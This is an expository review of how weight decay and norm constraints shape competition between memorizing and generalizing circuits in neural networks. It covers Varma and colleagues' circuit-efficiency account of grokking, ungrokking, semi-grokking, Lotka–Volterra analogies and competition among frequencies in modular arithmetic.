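*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that a cap on parameter norm appears whenever an optimizer limits the size of its updates and applies decoupled weight decay, as AdamW does. Which norm is capped depends on how the optimizer measures the size of its updates.

Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, limits how much its update can stretch any input direction, so it caps each matrix's singular values, which measure that stretching, at 1/λ. Another optimizer, Lion, moves every weight up or down by the same amount before decay. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) derived a cap of 1/λ on the magnitude of each weight. When they trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were within the cap of 0.1 after about 200 steps.

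Xie and Li's theorem for general norms also implies a cap on the norm of the whole network under normalized gradient descent, which scales the full update to a fixed length.

| Optimizer | What weight decay imposes | Is it shared by circuits on separate weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | A price of λ/2 per unit of squared norm | No |
| Normalized gradient descent | A cap of 1/λ on the norm of the whole network | Yes |
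| AdamW (under Xie and Li's conditions) and Lion | A cap of 1/λ on each weight | No |
| Muon | A cap of 1/λ on each singular value of a matrix | Only if they use the same direction in the same matrix |

Even a shared cap matters only when the network reaches it. Chen, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the function (x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂². At λ = 0.5 the cap is 2, so Lion still finds the true minimum at x₁ = 1.5. An L2 penalty of the same strength would move the minimum to x₁ = 1.2.

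### Training at a fixed norm

Some recent methods for training language models explicitly fix or limit the norm of the weights. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, rescale each weight matrix to a fixed norm after every step and use no weight decay. This gave a lower loss than well-tuned versions of Adam and Muon. Adding learnable scales for the rows and columns lowered the loss further, but these scales allow the total norm to vary again. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also replaces weight decay with a fixed norm. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) fixes only the largest singular value of each matrix, which limits the total norm without fixing it.

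If each matrix has its own fixed norm, a circuit in one layer cannot take norm from a circuit in another. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) discusses earlier methods that instead fix the combined norm of all the weights whose overall scale has no effect on the output, and concludes that this works much like weight decay. These methods are meant to improve training, and a separate experiment on grokking at fixed norm is more relevant to circuits.

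Ordinary weight decay can come close to a fixed total in networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. If such a layer directly follows a weight matrix, the size of the matrix doesn't affect the output. According to Hägele and colleagues, updates then tend to be roughly perpendicular to the weights, so each one increases the norm slightly. If every update has length ηc, where c is a constant, the squared norm grows by η²c² per step, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance at

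‖W‖² = ηc²/(2λ)

When a matrix's overall scale doesn't affect the output, the optimizer's settings determine its total norm, whatever circuits it contains. Only the circuits' relative sizes affect the output, so one circuit can gain influence only if the rest lose some.

D'Angelo and colleagues saw the norm of image classifiers settle into a narrow range, and they suggest that training with weight decay resembles movement on a sphere of fixed radius. Runs with different learning rates ended at the same norm and training loss but had different test errors, so a fixed total norm doesn't determine which solution a network finds.

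Circuits may have to share things other than norm. Varma and colleagues mention the limited capacity of narrow layers and interference between circuits. The width of a layer really is fixed, and weight decay does not change it.

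## When does one circuit take over, and when do several coexist?

In the two-circuit example with an L2 penalty, both circuits remained, one four times as strong as the other. That example assumed a circuit's output is proportional to its weights. In a network with several layers, the output depends on products of weights, and the number of weights in each product largely determines whether circuits coexist or one takes over.

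### The cost of splitting the work

The simplest deep circuit is a chain of L weights whose product, w, is the circuit's strength. Chains with the same strength can have different squared norms. In a chain of two weights with a strength of 1, weights of 1 and 1 have a squared norm of 2, while weights of 4 and 0.25 have a squared norm of about 16. The squared norm is smallest when all the weights have the same size, w^(1/L), so a chain of strength w has a squared norm of at least L·w^(2/L).

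Now suppose the network must produce a total output of 1 to fit the training data. It can use one chain at strength 1 or two chains at strength 1/2 each.

| Weights per chain | Squared norm of one chain at strength 1 | Squared norm of two chains at strength ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |

Splitting the output equally between two chains halves the total squared norm if each chain has one weight, and leaves it unchanged if each has two. With three weights per chain, the split raises the squared norm by 26 percent, because each half-strength chain still needs weights 0.79 times as large as those in a full-strength chain. For very long chains, the split nearly doubles the squared norm.

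Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, proved a general version of this for networks that add the outputs of many separate L-layer ReLU subnetworks. Weight decay on such a network is equivalent to limiting the sum of the subnetworks' strengths, each raised to the power 2/L. The deeper the subnetworks are, the more this favors having only a few active ones.

### A theorem about which circuits survive

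Varma and colleagues analyzed circuits of unequal efficiency in their Theorem D.4. They describe depth by a scaling exponent, κ: multiplying all of a circuit's weights by s multiplies its output by s^κ. For a chain of weights, or a ReLU network without biases (constants added to a neuron's input), κ is the number of layers. A circuit with norm Pᵢ at strength 1 therefore has norm Pᵢwᵢ^(1/κ) at strength wᵢ, and the L2 penalty is

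(λ/2) Σ Pᵢ² wᵢ^(2/κ)

The theorem assumes that:

- all circuits produce the same logits on the training examples when their strength is 1;
- training can only scale the circuits up or down, and their squared norms add up;
- the network has reached the global minimum of the total loss.

If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit, the one with the smallest P, has any strength. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P to the power −2κ/(2 − κ). (The theorem also allows for the case in which the best network has no active circuits at all.)

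For two circuits with norms of 1 and 2, κ = 1 gives a ratio of 4 to 1, as in the earlier example. With κ = 1.2 the ratio is 8 to 1, and with κ = 1.5 it is 64 to 1. At κ = 1.9 it is about 270 billion to 1, so the less efficient circuit has practically vanished before κ reaches 2.

The proof works by moving strength from one circuit to another. All the circuits give the same training logits, so the data loss depends only on their total strength, and such a move changes only the penalty. Suppose the circuit with norm 1 has strength 1 and the circuit with norm 2 has none. With κ = 1.2, moving 0.01 of strength to the second circuit adds 0.002 to its squared norm and removes 0.017 from the first, so the penalty falls. With κ = 3, the same move adds 0.19 and removes only 0.007, so the penalty rises. Relative to its size, the first bit of strength adds very little squared norm when κ is below 2 and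 a great deal when κ is above 2. Varma and colleagues call the effect above 2 "rich get richer".

Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 in a small simulation of grokking, with norms of 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing one. They also ran it with the generalizing circuit's norm raised to 4. Under the theorem, this circuit would still have a ninth of the total strength, but they report that it never grew, because it was also slower to learn. The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not find.

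### Two layers: a penalty on neurons

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) described the boundary case, κ = 2, before anyone had described grokking. It considered networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The L2 penalty is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, and the neuron then adds λ times the product of those norms to the loss. This product is the neuron's strength, so the penalty is proportional to strength rather than to its square.

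This kind of penalty is called an L1 penalty, and it can reduce a neuron's strength to exactly zero. Its slope stays at λ however weak the neuron becomes, so removing a neuron lowers the total loss if the neuron reduces the data loss by less than λ per unit of strength. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) states the same equivalence for networks in which every input has its own chain of two weights. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, trace an early version of the result to 1998. They extend it to deeper networks, where weight decay favors solutions with few active connections between neurons.

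Several solutions can tie for the lowest L1 penalty. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, note that for N training examples there is always a best network with at most N + 1 neurons, but other networks may be equally good. They trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons to fit the same 10 points. Both reached the lowest possible penalty, but their curves differed between the points. This is the tie in the middle row of the table, where each chain has two weights and equally efficient circuits can contribute to the output in any proportion.

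Training may also fail to find a sparse solution. According to *PathProx* (2022), ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds one, although *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which training for many steps removed whole neurons.

### Growth thresholds

To see how one circuit displaces another during training, consider circuits that are chains of two equal weights of size a. Each circuit's output is c·a², where the sensitivity, c, is higher for more efficient circuits. The data loss is the same as in the two-circuit example, so the shared gradient, g, is again 1 minus the total output. Under plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty,

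da/dt = (cg − λ)a

A circuit of any size grows if cg is greater than λ and shrinks if cg is smaller. Let λ = 0.1, and suppose a circuit with c = 1 develops first. It grows until g has fallen to 0.1, which happens at a strength of 0.9. A second circuit with c = 2 then has cg = 0.2, so it grows even if it starts out tiny. It stops when g reaches 0.05, at a strength of 0.95. By then cg for the first circuit is 0.05, half of λ, so that circuit shrinks towards zero. If the circuit with c = 2 develops first, the circuit with c = 1 never grows.

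The takeover can be slow. The second circuit's strength initially grows at a rate of 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.001 it would take about 69,000 steps to grow a millionfold. For most of that time, the circuit would hardly affect the output.

In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) derived a similar rule for ReLU neurons. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms grows only if its output, at unit size, correlates strongly enough with the remaining error. The threshold is λ/2 because their data loss is the squared error without the factor of one half. When they trained 200 neurons on four data points, the network fitted the points within about 450 epochs. The neurons' sizes leveled off around epoch 16,000, and the surviving neurons then had correlations close to the threshold.

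Many neurons survived, but they clustered around a few directions. Neurons with the same direction compute the same feature, so they are equally sensitive and do not displace each other. A network can therefore end up with a few features while many more neurons stay active. In further experiments, the neurons clustered around more directions than the target function contains.

Chains of three weights behave differently:

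da/dt = (cga − λ)a

The extra factor of a means that a circuit grows only if its weights are already larger than λ/(cg). At the start of training, when g is 1, this minimum is 0.1 for c = 1 and 0.05 for c = 2. Once the circuit with c = 1 has settled, its weights are about 0.96 and g is about 0.10. A circuit with c = 2 can then displace it only if its own weights are above 0.48. If they are smaller, they shrink to zero, even though the network would have a lower total loss if the second circuit replaced the first. With three or more layers, the circuit that develops first can therefore prevent a more efficient one from replacing it.

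*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, by Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), proves related results for networks without nonlinear neurons. With two layers of weights, the best network has all its weights at zero exactly when the signal, which measures how strongly the inputs and targets are related, is no greater than the decay. With three or more layers, zero is a local minimum however strong the signal is, so a network with small enough weights cannot start learning. Any nonzero solution must exceed a minimum size. They also trained three-layer networks with ReLU or tanh neurons, which got stuck at zero when the signal was weak, while linear regression, which has a single layer, did not.

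The minimum size may help explain the forgetting that Doshi and colleagues observed under strong weight decay. Their network's output scaled with the third power of the weights, and the ReLU neurons that prevented forgetting reduced this exponent to 2.

### Competitive exclusion

The rule for two layers closely resembles the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that when two species compete for the same resource, the better competitor eventually excludes the other. Gause formulated this principle in 1932, as Benaïm and Lobry (2016) recount in *Lotka Volterra with randomly fluctuating environments*. In simple models with one resource, the winner is the species that can survive on the least of it. For circuits, the resource is the shared gradient, g. A circuit survives as long as g is at least λ/c, which is 0.05 for the circuit with c = 2 and 0.1 for the one with c = 1.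 The first circuit reduces g below the level the second needs to survive.

The equations match too. With g = 1 − w₁ − w₂, as before, the growth rule becomes

dw₁/dt = 2w₁(c₁ − λ − c₁w₁ − c₁w₂)

with a corresponding equation for w₂. This is the Lotka–Volterra model of two competing species. Benaïm and Lobry give the condition under which one species always excludes the other, and the circuit with c = 2 meets it. The model predicts a final strength of 0.95 for this circuit from any starting point at which it is present, in agreement with the calculation above.

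Ecology also suggests how circuits can coexist. Species that live on different resources need not exclude each other, and the error on each training example can act as a separate resource. This fits the limit of N + 1 neurons for N examples. It also fits the experiments of Doshi and colleagues, where networks with little or no weight decay kept both generalizing and memorizing neurons, since a generalizing circuit could not remove the error on mislabeled training examples.

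Benaïm and Lobry proved that when two species compete in an environment that switches at random between two states, they may coexist, or the favored species may die out, even if both states favor the same species. Training on a different batch of examples at each step might affect competing circuits in a similar way. This would not apply to the main experiments of Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues, which did not use batches.

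The chain of three weights also has an ecological counterpart in the strong Allee effect, where a species dies out if its population falls below a minimum size.

### Where real networks differ

Taken literally, Theorem D.4 predicts that the transformers of Varma and colleagues will end up with a single kind of circuit. A path through such a network can cross six weight matrices (the embedding, two in the attention layer, two in the layer of neurons and the output matrix), which would put κ well above 2. Yet some of their networks settled at partial generalization, which they attribute to a mixture of memorizing and generalizing circuits. So at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail, or κ must be lower than the number of layers suggests.

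Sharing weights could make it easier for circuits to coexist. Suppose two circuits each have one weight of their own, and both outputs pass through a common second weight. For a total output of 1, using one circuit still requires a squared norm of 2, but splitting the work equally now requires only 1.41. If each circuit has two weights of its own and they share a third, both options require the same squared norm. In these chains, whether splitting the work lowers the norm depends on how many weights each circuit has to itself. Memorizing and generalizing circuits that use the same embedding and output matrices could therefore coexist in a deep network. Sharing might also help a new circuit get past the minimum size, because some of the weights it needs are already large.

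Many networks have no single scaling exponent. Biases, normalization layers and attention break the rule that scaling the weights by s multiplies the output by s^κ. Residual connections also break it, because they let signals skip layers and so create paths of different lengths through the network.

The assumption of identical logits is also doubtful. The trigonometric method gives every wrong answer a particular logit, and there is no reason to expect a memorizing circuit to produce the same ones. Memorization may also consist of many small circuits that each handle a few examples, so the generalizing circuit could displace some of them and leave others.

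Training changes what circuits compute as well as scaling them, so a circuit's norm at strength 1 is not fixed. Varma and colleagues speculate that some networks move through a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient than the last.

The growth thresholds hold for plain gradient descent. AdamW's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so a circuit may keep growing under AdamW even when cg is far below λ. This makes it easier for a new circuit to start growing.

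## Why does the generalizing circuit need less norm than the memorizing one?

Theorem D.4 and the growth thresholds show which circuit survives given each circuit's efficiency, but not why the generalizing circuit should be more efficient. Varma and colleagues propose that a memorizing circuit needs extra norm for every training example, while a circuit that carries out a rule needs the same norm for any number of examples. If so, the memorizing circuit should need less norm when the training set is small enough, which can be tested.

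Varma and colleagues explain grokking with three conditions: both kinds of circuit can fit the training examples, the generalizing one is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. Without the last condition, the network would generalize without first memorizing. They acknowledge that Davies, Langosco and Krueger named similar conditions earlier in 2023, but without tying the preference for the generalizing circuit to parameter norm.

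### A simulation and its two controls

Varma and colleagues tested whether these conditions are enough with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stand in for circuits. On training examples, both tables give the correct answer a logit of 1 and the other 112 answers a logit of 0. On unseen examples, the generalizing table is still right, while the memorizing table gives its logit of 1 to a wrong answer. Gradient descent adjusts only how strongly each table counts toward the output.

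Each strength is the product of two numbers, which let the researchers set the speed of learning. The first number starts at 0 for both tables, and the second starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing one. The gradient of each number is proportional to the other number, so the memorizing strength initially grows 40,000 times as fast as the generalizing strength.

In the main run, with norms of 1 for the generalizing table and 2 for the memorizing one, the memorizing table fitted the training examples first. The generalizing table didn't start to grow noticeably until around step 2,500, and then it replaced the memorizing table. Test loss fell late, as in grokking, and the total norm fell too.

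The first control raised the generalizing table's norm to 4 and kept it slow to learn. Test loss stayed high throughout, so slow learning alone does not produce late generalization. Theorem D.4 predicts that this table would get a ninth of the total strength, and even with that share it could not outweigh the memorizing table on unseen examples.

The second control restored the norm of 1 and gave both tables the same fast start. The generalizing table was then at least as strong as the memorizing table at every stage, and test loss closely followed training loss. In this simulation, efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up with, and the difference in speed causes the delay.

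Both differences are built into the simulation, so it can't show that real circuits have them. For evidence about speed in real transformers, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long networks took to memorize random answers and, separately, to learn modular division. On their fitted curve, memorizing takes about 15 epochs when the data fill 2 percent of a network's capacity and about 3,100 epochs when they fill half. Small networks therefore memorize slowly, and those that learned division faster than they could memorize generalized without delay. Across ten moduli, the network size at which the two times were equal had an almost perfect rank correlation with the size at which grokking began, but it was typically about 48 percent larger.

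### The cost of one more example

Suppose a network has been trained with weight decay, and its training set then gains one example. A generalizing circuit always answers the new example correctly already, so the data loss hardly changes and the same weights remain a good solution. A memorizing circuit nearly always gets it wrong and needs more norm to correct the mistake. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry describe the same difference in terms of weights. A general circuit reuses the same weights for many examples, while memorizing circuits use norm for each example separately.

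Song and Ye's transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. A random answer out of 115 possible ones contains 6.8 bits, so memorizing each one takes the capacity of nearly nine weights. Capacity is not the same as norm, but the amount of each that memorization requires grows with every example.

In the simplest case, each memorized example has its own weights, with a squared norm of m at strength 1, and the rule has a squared norm of G² for any number of examples. Memorizing D examples then takes a squared norm of mD. The two circuits are equally efficient when

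D = G²/m

Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two circuits need equal norm the critical dataset size, though they don't give a formula for it. The memorizing circuit needs less norm until the dataset reaches this size, after which the generalizing circuit needs less and grokking becomes possible.

The weight decay coefficient λ does not appear in the formula. It affects how strong the circuits become, but if the norms of both circuits grow with strength in the same way, the circuit that needs less norm at one strength needs less at every strength. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that the critical dataset size does not depend on λ, although λ may change how long grokking takes.

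The prediction could fail if the circuits scale differently. If the scaling exponent were 2 for the memorizing circuit and 3 for the generalizing circuit, the critical size would be proportional to the logit strength to the power −1/3. This would be hard to detect under cross-entropy because logits depend only weakly on λ. A tenfold increase in λ might lower a logit from 10 to about 7.7, which would raise the critical size by only 9 percent.

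### A model with an exact answer

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model simple enough to calculate how much norm each circuit needs. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals the label times a signal strength, ε. The other d inputs are random noise. The model multiplies the core feature by the product of two weights, multiplies each noise input by a single weight, and adds the results. The noise inputs happen to correlate slightly with the training labels, so the model can memorize the labels by choosing suitable weights for the noise.

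Fitting n labels using only the d noise inputs takes a squared norm of about n/(d − n) when n < d. Using only the core feature takes 2/ε, however many examples there are. The table applies Gning and Dohmatob's formula for the best solution to a case with 1,000 noise inputs, ε = 1 and very weak decay. They do not report these numbers.

| Training examples | Squared norm to memorize | Squared norm of the rule | Strength of the rule in the best solution | Accuracy on unseen examples |
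|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 667 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 76% |
| 900 | 9 | 2 | 0.89 | 99.6% |

The weight decay penalty for memorizing rises faster than the number of examples because the noise inputs leave less and less freedom to fit new labels. At 667 examples, the penalty is the same for both methods, and the best solution is an even mixture of them, with accuracy halfway between chance and perfect.

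These figures do not depend on λ as long as the decay is weak. That changes when the examples outnumber the noise inputs, because the noise inputs can no longer fit every label and the core feature survives only if ε(1 − d/n) is roughly greater than λ. Gning and Dohmatob tested a case with 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, for which this threshold is about 0.001. The model never reached the target 95 percent test accuracy with λ = 0.001, but it did with sufficiently weak decay or none. In this range, stronger decay increases the number of examples needed to learn the rule, so the critical size can depend on λ even in a very simple model.

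### Networks that only memorize or only generalize

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. The first was that memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalizing does not.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" compares the parameter norms of networks that only memorize and networks that only generalize. The memorizing networks were trained on random answers, which follow no rule. The generalizing networks were trained on large datasets and checked to confirm that more than 95 percent of the logits' norm came from the waves of the trigonometric method. The random seed, the weight decay strength λ and the dataset size varied between runs. The finished networks were sorted into six groups by the size of the correct logit, and norms were compared within each group. Memorizing networks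 needed more norm to produce the same logit when the dataset was larger, while generalizing networks needed the same norm at every dataset size.

Results varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. Across all the generalizing networks, those with larger norms did not visibly tend to have larger logits. The relation appeared only among runs with the same seed and dataset size but different λ. Some memorizing networks were even more efficient than generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed determines which version of a circuit a network finds, for example which key frequencies it uses.

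Using random answers may also slightly overstate the norm needed to memorize ordinary sums. A network can store 5 + 8 and 8 + 5 as one fact, but not if the two have different random answers. With 30 percent of all pairs in the training set, treating swapped pairs as one fact reduces the number of facts by only about 15 percent.

### Ungrokking

If memorizing needs less norm than generalizing on small datasets, a network that already generalizes should return to memorizing when its training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on a small subset. They tested seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds for each.

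Training accuracy remained perfect, but test accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero as subset size decreased, consistent with the second prediction. The curves for different values of λ almost coincided, consistent with the third prediction, that λ would not affect final test accuracy.

Ungrokking is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill as it learns something new. Here, however, the researchers only removed training examples. The generalizing circuit still answered every remaining example correctly, so the network's abandoning the rule is explained by a penalty on norm rather than by the removal alone. If grokking were slow only because a good representation is hard to find, a network that had already found one should have kept it.

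Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking on nine other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, where they continued training for 100,000 steps. The transition was independent of λ for most of these tasks, but not all.

Other experiments show that λ can determine whether a network generalizes from a given dataset. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with about 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10 from 80 percent of the pairs. It grokked in 20 percent of runs without decay, in 90 percent at λ = 0.1 and in none at λ = 1. This task has only 100 pairs, and Varma and colleagues had warned that when the set of possible inputs is small, even the complete dataset may not be large enough for the rule to need less norm than memorization.

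*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong et al., 2026) studies modular addition with squared error and an L2 penalty. In its theory, weight decay leaves some error after the network has fitted its training data, and this error keeps strengthening the features that the task needs. Decay also weakens those features. Above a critical decay strength λ, they stay too weak for the network to generalize, and at still higher λ the network cannot fit the training data. The theory's predictions matched the overall pattern across networks trained on an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and decay strengths.

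Neither experiment varied dataset size and λ together, so neither directly tests the claim about the critical size. Squared error also makes outputs more sensitive to λ than cross-entropy does. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, the part of the output that depends on one feature reaches only Λ/(Λ + 2λ) of its target, where Λ measures the feature's strength. Still, the results suggest the independence from λ holds only over a limited range.

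### Semi-grokking

The fourth prediction is that near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, the network should end up with either one circuit or a mixture of both. A mixture would give middling test accuracy after a delay, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it.

The researchers trained 200 networks from scratch, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83 percent. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy and then generalized fully. One network, trained on 1,532 examples, reached about 55 percent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100 percent. Later, its test loss rose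 again, which they could not explain.

Six runs out of 200 is a low rate, but the experiment's design made a low rate likely. Training takes extremely long near the critical size, so Varma and colleagues chose slightly larger datasets and relied on variation between seeds to produce a few evenly matched pairs of circuits. The experiment shows that semi-grokking can happen, but it doesn't establish how often to expect it. Varma and colleagues also expect many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalized fully with more training, so some of these mixtures of circuits may be temporary.

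### A critical size that depends on the starting point

A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached a test accuracy of around 70 percent. Networks that had already grokked kept about the same accuracy when retrained on only 800 to 1,000 examples. If the critical dataset size depended only on the efficiency of the two algorithms, the two dataset sizes should agree. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

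In a related set of runs on small datasets, networks starting from a grokked state always reached a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights, so the networks trained from scratch had not found the best solution. The growth thresholds for deep circuits may explain this, because a generalizing circuit that is already large can maintain itself under conditions in which a small one would never grow.

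Measured thresholds also depend on how long the networks are trained. *When Data Falls Short* puts the critical size at about 25 percent of all pairs, because no network trained from scratch on that much data or less generalized. For addition modulo 107, this is about 2,860 examples, well above the range in which many of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized. However, the runs lasted only 15,000 to 30,000 epochs. When the researchers instead trained new networks to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113, the new networks generalized from 20 percent of the pairs. Those probabilities carry extra information, so this result doesn't locate the critical size either, but it shows that networks can learn a general solution from fewer examples than the 25 percent threshold suggests.

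Measuring the two circuits inside one network is harder. Nobody knows the memorizing algorithm, so Varma and colleagues attribute the part of the logits that matches the waves of the trigonometric method to the generalizing circuit, and treat the rest as memorization. Both circuits raise the correct logit on training examples, so some memorization is probably counted as generalization. In some semi-grokking runs, the remainder even gave the correct answer a large negative logit. Doshi and colleagues avoid this problem by using wrong training labels, which only memorization can reproduce. The evidence for ungrokking and semi-grokking consists of test accuracies, so it does not depend on how the logits are divided.

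### Margins

The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. *Why Do You Grok?* discusses how gradient descent's tendencies to maximize the margin and minimize the norm may lead networks to solutions that generalize. In a network with a single scaling exponent, the solution with the largest margin for a given norm is also the one with the smallest norm for a given margin.

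Margin maximization is therefore better seen as a stricter version of efficiency than as a rival to it. It depends on the training example with the smallest margin, whereas Varma and colleagues measure the average correct logit and ignore the incorrect ones. It may also favor the generalizing circuit without weight decay, since cross-entropy alone can push training toward the maximum margin.

*Why Do You Grok?* also describes Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis that a network first fits the data with nearly fixed features and later learns better ones. The training set must be large enough to make generalization possible but small enough that it is not easy. This hypothesis also implies a minimum amount of data, but it does not by itself explain why a network that has already learned the rule would lose it.

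### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, compares solutions by how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Its main quantity, the local learning coefficient, is lower when there are more such settings. For n examples, the theory assigns each group of neighboring solutions, called a basin, a score of approximately

n × (training loss) + (learning coefficient) × log n

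Basins with lower scores are more probable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one with a lower learning coefficient. The score does not include parameter norm.

In the main experiment, a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples improved, which is the direction the account predicts.

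Their formulas, however, do not clearly predict it. For this network, they give a coefficient between about 2,780 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution and about 80,900 for a typical generalizing one. The generalizing solution has the lower coefficient only if it uses few distinct neurons, at most 343 to fall below the upper memorizing figure and at most 35 to fall below the lower one. Cullen and colleagues allow for this possibility, but they also found that the final coefficient grew in proportion to the network's width, and concluded that wide networks are not just small ones with redundant neurons. The two formulas are also hard to compare because the one for memorizing treats the first layer as fixed.

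The coefficient is also difficult to estimate. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial". *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* reported that early estimates detected the onset of generalization, but a reader replied that the falling training loss could explain the same change.

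### Complexity and the layout of the data

Other researchers argue that norm is the wrong quantity. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) treats network complexity as the key measure and norm as an insufficient substitute. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites Golechha's finding that grokking also occurs outside the range of norms that earlier work had associated with generalization. This finding counts against explanations based on total norm. It is less of a problem for explanations based on efficiency, meaning logit size relative to norm, because an efficient network can still have a large norm if its logits are also large.

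*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) attributes grokking to a uniformity that weight decay induces, which lets the network generalize from training examples to nearby ones. The layout of the training set can therefore limit the test accuracy that grokking reaches, which the paper demonstrates with datasets designed for this purpose. A critical dataset size based only on the number of examples does not account for their layout.

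### Reinforcement without norm

An argument older than the efficiency account does not involve norm. Each training example reinforces the circuits that help answer it, so a circuit that helps with many examples is reinforced more often than one that helps with a single example. This also helps it recover when training on other examples disturbs it. Over time, many narrow circuits should merge into fewer, more general ones.

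Under plain gradient descent with weight decay, this argument and the one about norm are largely the same. The data loss is an average over D examples, so it pushes a weight that serves one example 1/D as hard as a weight that serves all of them. In the simple case above, a memorized example settles at a strength of g/(λmD) and the rule at g/(λG²), where g is the shared gradient. These strengths are equal when D = G²/m, which is again the critical dataset size.

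Without a penalty on norm, more frequent reinforcement would favor the rule on datasets of any size, and we would have no reason to expect ungrokking. The argument also suggests that networks should learn the rule first, but in grokking they memorize the training data first.

A reader's comment on *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking* uses a toy model with 101 weights to suggest why memorization comes first. Adam moves all the weights at the same speed, so the model initially relies heavily on memorization. Weight decay later brings it close to the solution with the smallest norm. Another possible reason, suggested by Kaarel and Dmitry, is that each memorizing circuit is so small that random changes during training can easily start it.

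But Dmitry also reports that in experiments on modular addition, Adam and high learning rates made networks more likely to generalize than to memorize. This result is hard to reconcile with the toy model, and a difference in norm alone does not explain it. Varma and colleagues list the slow development of generalizing circuits among the questions their account leaves open.

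## Do circuits that all generalize compete with one another?

A difference in efficiency can explain why a generalizing circuit replaces a memorizing one, but networks also discard circuits that would generalize. Addition modulo 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, and the transformer of Nanda and colleagues kept five. Efficiency can't explain why it kept those five. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 113 preserves the addition table but turns each frequency into another, so circuits built on different frequencies need the same norm. The choice must come from the random starting weights or the selection of training examples.

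One generalizing circuit could come to dominate another in two ways. In a race, the circuits grow independently and one gets ahead by starting faster. In displacement, one circuit's growth causes an established circuit to shrink. Removing the dominant circuit would keep a displaced circuit from shrinking, but it would not change how the slower circuit grows in a pure race.

### Frequencies as species

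In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare frequencies to species that compete for a fixed amount of resources. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, which has 29 frequencies. An embedding matrix turns each number into a list of 128 values, and two hidden layers of 100 neurons process the lists for both numbers. A random embedding contains every frequency to some degree, and they measured each frequency's strength, or signal, by its squared size in the embedding. After training, three to five frequencies had strong signals, and the rest had fallen almost to zero.

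Frequencies with a strong initial signal were more likely to survive. For each of ten starting embeddings, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks with different training sets and different starting weights in the other layers. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

They also strengthened or weakened a single frequency before training. It survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the average, and rarely when they made it much weaker. A head start therefore makes a frequency more likely to survive. The experiment doesn't show that a surviving frequency displaces the others, because it measured only whether the altered frequency survived.

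In another experiment, they gave two frequencies a substantial signal and set all the others close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, even when the second was also strong. The second survived more often the stronger it was.

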